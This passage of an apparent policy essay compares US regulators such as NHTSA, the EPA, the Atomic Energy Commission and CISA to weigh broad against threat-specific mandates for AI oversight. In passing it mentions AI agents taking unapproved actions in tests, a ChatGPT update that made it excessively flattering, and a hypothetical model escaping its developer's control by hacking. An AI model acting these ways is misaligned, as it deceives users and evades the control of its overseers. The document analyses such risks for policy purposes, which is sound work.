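The rewrite kept the words "unreasonable risk" but changed what the agency had to do to act on them. The EPA now ignores cost when deciding whether a chemical poses such a risk and considers it only when choosing a restriction, which no longer has to be the "least burdensome" one. The agency can order tests more easily, must decide on the safety of each new chemical, and has deadlines for reviewing old ones. By the end of 2024 it had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals it reviewed under the new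 law, including chrysotile asbestos, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. In those eight years it issued as many restrictions as in the law's first three decades, but the asbestos ban came 33 years after the court's decision.

### How far AI resembles each case

The breadth of these laws mattered less than what officials had to prove. NHTSA can count failures and leave the manufacturer to find a remedy, while OSHA and the EPA have had to establish how dangerous something was and identify a workable precaution themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a car passing a school bus is much easier to observe than a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure. Chemicals would have been harder to regulate than cars under any burden of proof. The 2016 rewrite of the Toxic Substances Control Act is better evidence, since the EPA issued restrictions faster once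 it had less to prove, although new deadlines also helped.

An AI model that runs on its developer's computers resembles a Waymo taxi in that the developer can monitor it and update it for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, within days of its release. A regulator with NHTSA's power could have treated the complaints as a record of failures, without having to explain how the model's training had caused them. The same approach would suit the AI agents that took unapproved action in the July 2026 tests, because nobody could have traced their behaviour to a single faulty part.

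However, Waymo's fixes for school buses and construction zones did not hold, even though the company had a fairly narrow task, detailed data and full control of its cars. A chatbot or general-purpose agent faces a much wider range of situations. An AI regulator would need the power to demand a fix, test it, and keep the product restricted until the fix passed.

Harm to chatbot users looks more like the roofing case. When someone with no obvious illness becomes delusional after months of conversation, a company can argue that the cause was an unusual vulnerability it did not know about. The Ohio roofer made nearly the same argument and won. A law modelled on the general duty clause would be open to this defence, and officials would also have to say which precautions the company should have taken. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by counting cases across millions of users, but it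 would need to obtain the figures and compare them with the rate among similar people who do not use chatbots.

Slow harms such as job losses or a growing dependence on AI more closely resemble the harms from chemicals. They build up over years and have several causes, so a regulator that had to prove an unreasonable risk before acting might achieve as little as the EPA did before 2016. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar difficulty for much faster dangers. The Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing an emergency order, and the best evidence may be inside the developer's laboratory. A licence would instead require the developer to show that its model is safe, as drug makers must for new drugs.

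Recalls also work only if society survives the first failures, which is not safe to assume for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A known cause can count as a defect before anyone is hurt, but developers can seldom identify the exact cause inside a model, so this rule would help only if officials accepted test results as evidence. A recall also wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people who already have copies install it.

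## What happened when one US agency was given all of atomic energy?

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. Unlike NHTSA, OSHA and the EPA, which regulate things that mostly belong to others, the AEC owned much of what it oversaw. It made nuclear weapons, ran the laboratories and, from 1954, both promoted and licensed private nuclear power stations. Congress abolished it in 1974. Much of what went wrong happened because the AEC had to make an industry grow as well as keep it safe, so its breakup is limited evidence against putting one agency in charge of a whole technology.

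### Three jobs for one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a government monopoly under the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act focused mainly on weapons and secrecy, and it left no room for private companies to use the technology commercially. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, attributes this change less to officials' fear of running out of electricity than to their fear of losing a race for civilian nuclear power to the Soviet Union. The 1954 Act required the AEC to continue the weapons programme, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards.

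The safety mandate was broad. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. Before granting the permit, the AEC wanted "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Reactors were new and their designs varied, so officials applied this general standard case by case. The head of the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

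The AEC answered to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members came from both houses of Congress. Power Magazine describes it as arguably the most powerful committee in congressional history. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and three committee members helped set the AEC's budget in the Senate. But the committee mostly wanted reactors built sooner. In 1956, two Democrats on the committee proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, which Congress narrowly rejected. The AEC preferred to leave construction to private companies and worried about scaring them off. One commissioner, Willard Libby, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

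### A permit for a reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of outside experts reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip at a budget hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency was still considering the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the experts' doubts. The AEC offered the experts' report to the Joint Committee only in confidence and refused to give Michigan's governor a copy.

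The commissioners granted the permit in August by three votes to one, with Murray against. They had some grounds for optimism, because the company had agreed to run tests to resolve the experts' questions before it applied for an operating licence. But Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one until it was satisfied about safety. He said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

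The Joint Committee was furious. Its staff considered splitting the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between separate agencies, but advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead required the AEC to publish the advisory committee's reports on licence applications and to hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, had attached them to a bill the AEC badly wanted.

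### The accident study and the liability cap

While Congress was considering Anderson's bill on insurance for nuclear accidents, the Joint Committee asked for an estimate of how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory completed the study, WASH-740, in 1957. It covered an accident in which a reactor suddenly loses its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building fail. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the estimate was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds 43,000 injuries and says a 1965 update raised the figures to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion.

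The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. At that rate, 100 reactors running for 40 years each would have a 0.4 percent chance of at least one such accident. If the estimate was 100 times too low, the chance would be about 33 percent.

Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million, which was 8 percent of the damage estimated in the Brookhaven study. Anderson picked the government's share rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry unlimited cover.

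Walker and Wellock consider the Act's purpose largely promotional, though it also helped potential victims, who might otherwise have had to sue a bankrupt utility, and Congress could vote them more money. Because the cap meant that owners would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents, the public depended more heavily on the AEC to prevent them. The agency deserves some credit for publishing WASH-740. Time magazine later judged that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

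### Warm water

A nuclear plant makes steam to drive its turbines, then cools the steam with water from a river, lake or sea. The water usually goes back 10 to 20°F (about 6 to 11°C) warmer, which can harm fish and encourage unpleasant algae. Coal and oil plants also discharged warm water, but nuclear plants used their heat less efficiently and released more of it. By the late 1960s, "thermal pollution" had become a national controversy.

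The AEC maintained that it had authority over radiation only. U.S. Senate hearings had found that its rules prohibited testimony about any other kind of pollution. In 1967, when a company wanted to build the Vermont Yankee plant on the Connecticut River, Vermont, New Hampshire and Massachusetts offered evidence that warm water from the plant would stop fish from reaching their spawning grounds and leave the river less able to absorb treated sewage. Under those rules, the AEC's licensing board refused to hear it. On the last day of the hearing, the company announced that it would add cooling towers, but AEC officials checked the plans only for their effect on radiation safety.

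New Hampshire took the AEC to a federal appeals court and lost. Judge Frank Coffin (1969), in *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission*, noted that the Atomic Energy Act referred repeatedly to the "health and safety of the public" without defining it. He agreed that the phrase, read ordinarily, might cover some of the harm from warm water. But he found that Congress had been thinking only of radiation in 1954 and the AEC had read the Act that way ever since. Congress had also recently put off several bills that would have made the AEC consider heat. He ruled for the AEC "with regret", and warned that the law, as the AEC read it, left a "serious gap" in the public's protection from new technology.

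The federal water pollution agency could not fill that gap in time. Sports Illustrated's *The nukes are in hot water* (1969), published a week after the ruling, reported that the agency could act only after a company had built its plant and done the damage. The magazine accused the AEC of protecting power companies from the cost of cooling equipment. Walker and Wellock call the article distorted and exaggerated, but they confirm that the AEC opposed bills giving it authority over waste heat unless those bills held coal and oil plants to the same conditions.

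The AEC oversaw an entire technology, but in practice its safety mandate covered a single hazard. The Act's general wording did not prevent this, because the agency and the court both interpreted it according to what had worried legislators in 1954. The same could happen to an AI law that refers only to "serious risk to public safety", if the debates before it passes are all about bioweapons and hacking. Drafters who want such a phrase to cover unforeseen dangers should say so in the text.

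The AEC's promotional role gave it a motive to read its powers narrowly, but its complaint about coal and oil plants was fair. Warm water harms a river the same way whatever fuel heated it. An agency that covers only one technology cannot regulate such a hazard evenly, whereas a water agency can. Congress eventually gave the AEC authority over heat in a law that also applied to most coal and oil plants. By 1971 the designs for most new nuclear plants on inland waters included cooling systems, largely because utilities had found that lawsuits and delays cost them more than cooling towers.

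### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their activities. The AEC did as little as it thought the law allowed. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments instead of making its own, and to discuss environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised them. It also put off considering these issues until March 1971.

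Environmentalists sued over a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery" of the new law. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) explained that the AEC now had to follow every procedural step in the law, and that the ruling was a warning to all other federal agencies.

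The New Hampshire and Calvert Cliffs rulings came only two and a half years apart, and the main difference was the new environmental statute. With it, Congress had widened what the AEC had to consider without listing any new hazards. But the statute mostly governed what agencies had to study and set no standard for how much harm they could accept.

The AEC also had practical reasons to resist. Between 1965 and 1970, its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months, and utilities complained bitterly.

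James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided with his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting that the AEC would no longer "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles" and would act as a referee for the public.

### The emergency cooling hearings

Schlesinger also inherited a dispute about reactor accidents. Utilities were ordering reactors of 800 megawatts or more, although nobody had run one much larger than 200. The AEC's advisory committee warned, and an AEC task force agreed in 1967, that melted fuel from a reactor that large might break through the containment building, which had been the last line of defence. Safety now depended on emergency core cooling, the equipment that floods the fuel with water if the normal supply fails. The AEC was planning to test this equipment with a special reactor in Idaho, but it moved money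 from that project to fast breeder reactors, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the result did not prove real systems would fail. But the researchers had not expected the result, and that cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident.

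The AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from the Joint Committee, while it prepared interim rules for emergency cooling. It published the rules in June 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded two years earlier, called them vague and meaningless, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts.

The AEC then held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973, which took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made a few small but important changes to the interim one. The hearings revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed, and the newspaper coverage further damaged the agency's reputation.

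### The breakup

By 1973 the AEC had few defenders. One critic said giving it both roles was like letting a fox guard the henhouse, while utilities wanted faster licences. After the Arab oil embargo that autumn, President Nixon pressed Congress to combine federal energy research in one agency and create another to license nuclear plants, which he hoped would get plants approved faster. The reform therefore appealed both to people who thought the AEC was too lenient and to those who thought it was too slow.

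The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and declared that separating its regulatory work from its other functions was in the public interest. Two new agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), opened on 19 January 1975.

| Work | New agency |
|---|---|
| Licensing and inspecting commercial reactors | NRC |
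| Protecting commercial nuclear material from theft | NRC |
| Safety research to support licensing | NRC |
| Developing new reactors | ERDA |
| Nuclear weapons and naval reactors | ERDA |
| Coal, solar and geothermal research from other agencies | ERDA |

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the Senate bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), set out the case for the split. The committee wanted a coordinated search for new sources of energy, and it acknowledged growing criticism that the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power conflicted with its job of regulating it. It called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In the 1969 budget year, regulation received $9 million of the $239 million the AEC had for developing and regulating civilian reactors, or less than 4 percent. By 1974 its share was 14 percent. Only 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees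 worked in the division.

Separating the weak regulatory division from the stronger one would not by itself strengthen it, so the committee wanted the regulator to have its own safety researchers, with access to ERDA's laboratories. It would then not have to rely on the developers' research. This was a sensible answer to the staffing problem that had deterred Congress in 1957.

The split did not end self-regulation. The NRC would license a few of ERDA's demonstration reactors, but an official inside ERDA would oversee safety at its weapons plants and most of its research facilities. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, and by the early 1980s both the department and the NRC had survived attempts to dismantle them (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

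### Three Mile Island

The NRC (2014) has credited the split with ensuring credible oversight of the industry. The NRC is not a neutral judge of this, but the split did make a difference. At the AEC, commissioners who also wanted to build reactors could overrule the regulatory staff, whereas the NRC's commissioners had only safety and security to consider.

Their independence did not help them foresee the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the instruments were unclear, and the operators misunderstood the problem and turned the cooling down to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped. Later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

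Both the AEC and the NRC had assumed that a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of such an accident, and had paid much less attention to small faults that operators could make worse. Similar faults had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The agencies' authority over the danger did not help because officials were looking for it in the wrong place, as are testers of AI agents who look at one agent at a time.

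Broad authority did help afterwards. The NRC suspended new operating licences, tightened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and set up an office to study data from working reactors. It could do most of this without waiting for Congress to add operator error to a list of hazards. By contrast, the AEC had believed thermal pollution was outside its powers, and Congress took years to give it that authority.

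After the accident, the NRC required every plant to have an evacuation plan. It needed state and local governments to take part but had no power to make them. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Massachusetts refused for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire.

### A partial return to promotion

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to work efficiently and not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months. During a government shutdown later that year, the NRC stopped normal operations but said in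 a notice on its website that it would continue critical work under the order.

These changes do not recreate the AEC, because the NRC still does not develop reactors or pay companies to build them. Excessive caution also does harm if it keeps coal plants running longer. The deadline is more worrying, because it pressures officials to decide while a safety question is still unanswered. The AEC's commissioners approved the reactor near Detroit under much the same pressure, even without a legal deadline.

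### Was the problem promotion or breadth?

In 1974 Congress took away the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power but left it in charge of safety across the civilian industry. Legislators evidently thought the conflict of interest was a bigger problem than the breadth of the regulator's mandate.

The AEC's worst decisions support them. The conflict best explains the Detroit permit, the diversion of money from safety research and the secrecy about the Idaho tests. In each case people inside the agency or advising it had raised a reasonable concern, and officials who wanted the industry to grow overrode or hid it. Giving the agency a shorter list of hazards would have made no difference, because any list for nuclear power would include reactor accidents.

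The AEC's broad mandate caused other problems. The commissioners had weapons, laboratories and reactor development to run, so they left most regulation to a small division. When the environmental law gave that division more work, the AEC tried to pass it to other agencies. The breadth also helped, because the AEC owned the laboratories that discovered the cooling problem. A regulator with no laboratories might have learned about it much later, from a company with strong reasons to keep quiet.

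The two problems can still occur together. Legislators who make one agency responsible for a whole technology may be tempted to have it promote that technology too, and an AI office in the Department of Commerce would have colleagues whose job is to promote American industry. A law can reduce this risk by giving the office no promotional duties, a separate budget and the right to publish its findings.

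### Who owned the technology

The biggest difference between early nuclear power and AI is ownership. In 1946 the US government owned the laboratories, the nuclear material and the secrets. Even after 1954 it lent companies the fuel for their reactors, and it had been running reactors for years before companies built any. Private companies developed today's frontier AI models and hold them, along with much of the computing power and most of the expertise. An AI regulator would therefore need legal rights of access to the kinds of things that the AEC already owned.

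Ownership also affects the case for having a regulator promote the technology. The AEC encouraged nuclear power partly because utilities were nervous about its costs and dangers, and few would invest without help. AI developers have not needed persuading to invest, so Congress would have no need to give an AI regulator a mandate to promote the industry. The regulator could still face pressure to go easy on developers, either from the companies or from officials who fear losing a race with China.

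Nuclear plants are also easier to supervise than AI models. When Congress was debating the breakup, the country had 43 working reactors, all at fixed sites, and inspectors could measure the radiation they released. An AI model can run in many places at once, and nobody has a single measure of how dangerous it is.

A body in charge of all of AI would probably face disputes like the one over warm water far more often, because fraud, discrimination and hacking also happen without AI and other agencies already deal with them. Radiation from reactors, by contrast, came from the technology itself, and the AEC was the obvious agency to handle it. The closest equivalent in AI is loss of control, which no older agency was set up to deal with.

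## Which kind of mandate is easier to hold to account?

Congress supervised the Atomic Energy Commission closely, but the committee responsible mostly wanted more reactors, so the supervision did little for safety. To hold a regulator to account for careful regulation, legislators have to want it and be able to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. A threat-specific mandate helps with the second, because a senator can ask the head of an office assigned four specific threats how many models it has tested for bioweapons risk and compare the answer with the law. Under a broad mandate to address "serious AI risk", the head of the office could defend almost any choice of work.

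### When it pays to trust an agency

Political scientists often analyze mandates using a simple model of delegation. A legislature wants an outcome of 0 but has to write the law before it knows the conditions, which have variance σ². An agency can observe the conditions and adjust policy to them, but it prefers a different outcome, b. The legislature's loss is the square of the actual outcome's distance from 0, so one large error adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same total.

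A fixed rule cannot adjust to conditions, so its average loss is σ². An agency with full discretion offsets changes in conditions and produces b every time, so its loss is b². Discretion is therefore better if b² is less than σ².

As an invented example, suppose half of new AI models need 6 weeks of safety testing, the other half need 14, and the loss is the square of the error in weeks. A law that requires 10 weeks for every model is wrong by 4 weeks each time, for a loss of 16. An agency can tell the two kinds apart, but its cautious officials always require 3 weeks too many. They set 9 weeks and 17 weeks, for a loss of 9, so the legislature should trust them. If they required 5 weeks too many, the loss would be 25 and the fixed rule would be better.

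The legislature can also let the agency decide but set a maximum of 14 weeks. The agency that adds three weeks would then require 9 weeks for the simpler models, which is three weeks too long and happens half the time, and the correct 14 weeks for the others.

| Average loss | Always 10 weeks | Full discretion | Discretion up to 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency adds 3 weeks | 16 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Agency adds 5 weeks | 16 | 25 | 12.5 |

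With the maximum in place, even the agency that adds five weeks does better than the fixed rule.

A closed list limits discretion more bluntly. The agency decides how much testing to require for the listed dangers and can require none for anything else. This works well if the unlisted dangers seldom need testing, or if the agency would handle them very badly. But if a new danger needs ten weeks of tests and the law allows none, the loss is 100. The 14-week maximum has the same weakness, since a model that needed 20 weeks would produce a loss of 36. Both limits depend on legislators knowing the range of conditions in advance, and they often don't with AI.

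The apparent advantage of discretion also depends on the agency knowing how much testing each AI model needs. If the officials who add three weeks also overestimate the need by three weeks half the time and underestimate it by three weeks the other half, their average loss doubles to 18, slightly more than the fixed rule's. Uncertainty about AI is a reason to delegate only if officials know more than legislators do.

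### What legislators do in practice

*How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* finds that more than 99 percent did from 1947 to 2016, but the amount they delegate varies a great deal. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) measured how much was delegated in 257 important US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They took the share of each law's main provisions that gave the executive branch discretion, then reduced it according to how many of fourteen kinds of control the law contained, such as time limits, public hearings and compulsory reports. A law that gave discretion in half its main provisions and contained seven of the fourteen controls would score 25 percent.

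The average score was only 18 percent. It was about four points lower when the president's party did not control both houses of Congress, as the model predicts, because legislators then expect agencies to want different things than they do. Congress gave agencies more discretion on complex subjects. Epstein and O'Halloran think airline safety is an ideal subject to delegate, since it is technical, Congress and the president both want fewer accidents, and failures are easy to see. AI is at least as technical, but its failures can be much harder to see.

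The index counts provisions without weighing them, which is a drawback when comparing mandates. A sentence giving an office power over all serious AI risk would count no more than one letting it choose the format of a form.

State laws show a similar pattern. In *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001) counted the words that 48 states added in 1995 and 1996 to their laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They treated more words as a sign that agencies had less discretion. Alaska, for example, used about 600 words to tell its health department to start at least two pilot projects in managed care. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words to set up similar projects, and specified who should enrol and where clinics should go.

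Outside the South, legislatures wrote more when one party held both chambers and the other held the governorship, but only if they paid members more than about $11,000 a year. Huber and colleagues used pay as a sign of whether legislators had the experience and time to write detailed law. In the same political situation, legislatures that could veto an agency's rules wrote about 25,000 fewer words. The pattern did not hold in the southern states on their own, where the parties differed less on policy. Huber and Shipan (2002) later applied the theory to nineteen parliamentary democracies in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*.

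These studies explain when legislators restrict an agency, but not whether the restrictions make it serve the public better. The veto result suggests that legislators will accept a vaguer law if they can easily correct the agency afterwards. The studies also suggest that a short list of dangers in an AI bill may reflect distrust of the president as much as a judgement about which dangers are worst. Farhang (2021) finds that Congress has increasingly designed laws to limit bureaucratic and presidential power as the parties have moved apart.

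### Judging an agency with many goals

Officials seldom get bonuses for good results, so much of their motivation comes from their reputations and career prospects. In *The economics of career concerns, part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) modelled what happens when such officials have several missions. The more missions they have, the less their results show about their ability and effort, and the less reason they have to work hard. The problem is worse if the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which ones the officials are pursuing.

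An AI office with a broad mandate might spend a year producing excellent work on deepfakes and nothing on bioweapons. Its head could tell Congress that deepfakes were the priority, and legislators would struggle to tell whether this was a sensible decision or an excuse. If the law had required the office to work on bioweapons, everyone could see that it had failed.

In *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023), Tirole later applied the argument to central banks that take on climate change. He added that politicians can use an agency's wider mission as an excuse for not acting themselves. But another of his arguments counts against dividing AI oversight among many narrow bodies. If central banks, courts, competition authorities and ministries are all responsible for climate policy, he wrote, nobody may be accountable for it.

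Some AI companies and legislators want an AI version of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) instead proposes several private evaluators, each for one kind of danger. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise the evaluator for hacking, and the health department the one for biological risks. Frazier argues that agencies with experts in the subject could hold these evaluators to account more easily than a new AI regulator could control one evaluator for everything. That seems right for hacking and biology, but Frazier names no agency to supervise an evaluator for loss of control, which he also counts among the real risks of frontier AI. The American testing centre would set minimum standards for all the evaluators, so it might end up supervising that one by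 default.

A broad agency may also neglect part of its job unintentionally. Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies do too little on hard-to-measure goals that compete with easily measured ones. This can happen even if the officials are honest, work hard and want what Congress wants. Congress rewards what it can see, so the agency moves its staff to work that produces visible results. Critics have accused the US Forest Service of favouring timber production in this way over its duties to wildlife and recreation.

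Misuse is easier to test for than misalignment, as MIRI told Romney's group. Officials can ask a model fifty questions about bioweapons and report how many useful answers it gave. A low rate of misaligned behaviour, by contrast, may mean that the model is safe or that the testers looked in the wrong place. If Biber is right, an office in charge of both dangers will do too much work on misuse and too little on misalignment, even if its staff consider misalignment the bigger danger. Legal authority over misalignment does not ensure that anybody works on it, which is a problem for supporters of broad mandates, who often use misalignment as an example of what a list of threats can miss.

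The neglect should be less serious where the two jobs overlap. A model that escaped its developer's control would probably need to hack into something, so engineers testing for hacking skill could also watch for unapproved behaviour. Biologists who test for bioweapons risk would have less to contribute on misalignment.

Biber describes several remedies, all of which have drawbacks. Congress could give the neglected goal to a separate agency, order the existing agency to develop better measures, or let another agency comment on its decisions or even block them. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating missions can lead to poor coordination, and that ranking them can lead agencies to neglect the lowest-ranked ones. Similarly, Lee (2019) objects that telling agencies to concentrate on a core mission encourages selective attention. For AI, a separate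 misalignment team with its own budget looks like the best of these remedies, because its leaders could not satisfy Congress with figures about bioweapons. Misalignment is the hardest threat to specify, but the team would in effect have a threat-specific mandate.

### How firms can influence each design

Somebody has to decide what a general standard means in practice, and the regulated firms usually know most about the subject. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, lists several ways this can lead to capture. Companies can afford more lobbyists than consumer groups can, officials may hope for jobs in the industry, and consultants may work for the regulator and the companies at once. A regulator that depends on industry fees may become beholden to the firms that pay them. In AI, the regulator may also have to rent computing power for its tests from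 Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products themselves.

A closed list of hazards does not prevent this if the standard remains vague. The FRONTIER Act has a closed list, but would only require the largest developers to reduce the listed risks to an "acceptable" level. Each developer would write its own safety framework, then choose a licensed outside verifier to judge it every six months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects competition to reward good verifiers, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But a developer may prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the highest ratings proved badly wrong. The bill's main protection against leniency is oversight by the Commerce Department, which would set rules on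 independence, receive each assessment at the same time as the developer, and be able to revoke a verifier's licence.

Firms can influence a precise law too, and although its detail shows who wrote it, it doesn't show for whose benefit. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 set import duties in great numerical detail and left officials little discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran recount that Congress largely left the numbers to the industries themselves, which "had a field day writing the statute". They also point out that Congress writes tax law in detail partly so that legislators can give tax breaks to particular industries.

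A company could benefit most from what an AI law leaves out. A firm that sells companion chatbots would be happy with a mandate that lists only weapons threats, and it could help bring that about without persuading anyone of anything false, just by letting other people talk about bioweapons. Firms that want to weaken a general standard have to keep winning arguments with the regulator, but they do so in technical meetings that few outsiders follow. Firms that want to shape a list have to win only once, while journalists and rival groups are watching the bill. It is hard to say which is easier, and the answer probably depends on how much public attention the bill gets.

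Accusations of capture are also easier to make than to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), want critics to show three things: what the public interest required, that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately pushed for this shift, effectively enough to explain it. Critics of a lax regulator might be able to show only the first two.

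### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service is a good test of this standard. From 1982 the agency, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed for oil and gas drilling, regulated the drilling and collected the government's revenue from it. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010 spilled millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, critics blamed this combination of jobs. Within about a month, the department announced that it would break up the agency. A separate revenue office opened that October, and a year later the department split safety regulation from leasing.

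*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) found some support for the critics in the scores the White House budget office gave 144 federal agencies between 2002 and 2008. Agencies that combined regulation with other kinds of work met fewer of their goals. But they did about equally badly on regulation and on their other work, so the scores don't suggest that they sacrificed regulation. Confusion about goals explained only part of the difference.

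Carrigan's history of the Minerals Management Service also weakens the usual explanation. The staff who collected revenue worked largely apart from those who oversaw drilling, so revenue collection is very unlikely to have distracted from oversight. Leasing and safety were more closely linked, but the Interior Department had combined them in 1982 because the two agencies that previously shared the work had failed to coordinate. Carrigan concludes that the agency favoured drilling over safety mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil and gas.

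If he is right, the agency was lax but Carpenter and Moss's third condition remains unproven. Oil companies may have helped create the political pressure, but showing that would require separate evidence. The case also gives little support to the view that a narrower mandate would have made the agency stricter, because a body that regulated only drilling safety would have answered to the same politicians. In a related result, the later paper *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two if the tasks need coordination.

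For AI, this is a reason to keep tests for different dangers in one body, since they need the same access to models and often the same engineers. It is a much weaker reason for the same body to promote the industry as well.

### Mission creep and the backlash to it

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows how a fairly specific mandate can expand in practice. Congress created it in November 2018 to help protect computer networks and critical infrastructure, which by then included election systems. During the 2020 election, CISA ran a web page correcting false rumours about voting. It also forwarded state and local election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies, which decided for themselves whether to remove the posts.

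The agency's reasoning was understandable, since a false message about the date of an election can stop people voting just as a hacked register can. But many Republicans saw the work as government censorship, and in 2023 a House committee's staff accused CISA of colluding with the companies. Two states and several social media users sued federal officials. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they had not shown they were entitled to seek an injunction, and sent the case back to the lower courts. In early 2025 the new Trump administration put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave. It also ended funding for a centre that shared warnings of cyberattacks among election offices, so the backlash reached work that was well within the agency's original job.

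In the delegation model's terms, Congress and CISA had similar goals on hacking but could have very different ones on speech. A list of threats is most useful for keeping an agency out of subjects like speech, where such differences are likely. CISA's mandate did this poorly because a term like "critical infrastructure" can cover a lot, and "cyber threat" in an AI law could be stretched in the same way. The text still gave critics a standard for judging the agency. If the mandate had covered all serious risks to elections, they could have called the work unwise but not outside the agency's job.

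Expansion is sometimes justified. Tirole defends central banks that went beyond their usual role in a financial crisis, because nobody had foreseen the circumstances and governments were deadlocked. He is less sympathetic to their expansion into climate change, which legislators have known about for decades. This distinction would also be useful for AI oversight. An office could fill a gap in its mandate by responding to a danger nobody had imagined, but it would be overruling legislators if it took on a danger they knew about and left out. By that standard, CISA should have asked Congress first, since Russia's online campaign around the 2016 election had made the problem well known two years before the agency existed.

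### Controls on a broad body

Supporters of a broad mandate can reply that Congress has many ways to control an agency besides limiting it to a list of hazards. It can demand reports, hold hearings, cut budgets, let companies appeal, or make powers expire unless it renews them. Of the laws Epstein and O'Halloran studied, 55 percent required reports and half put a time limit on some of the authority they delegated. Only 7 percent provided for someone outside the agency to review its work. The Romney bill's requirements to send Congress test rubrics and yearly figures would have worked equally well for an office with a broader mandate.

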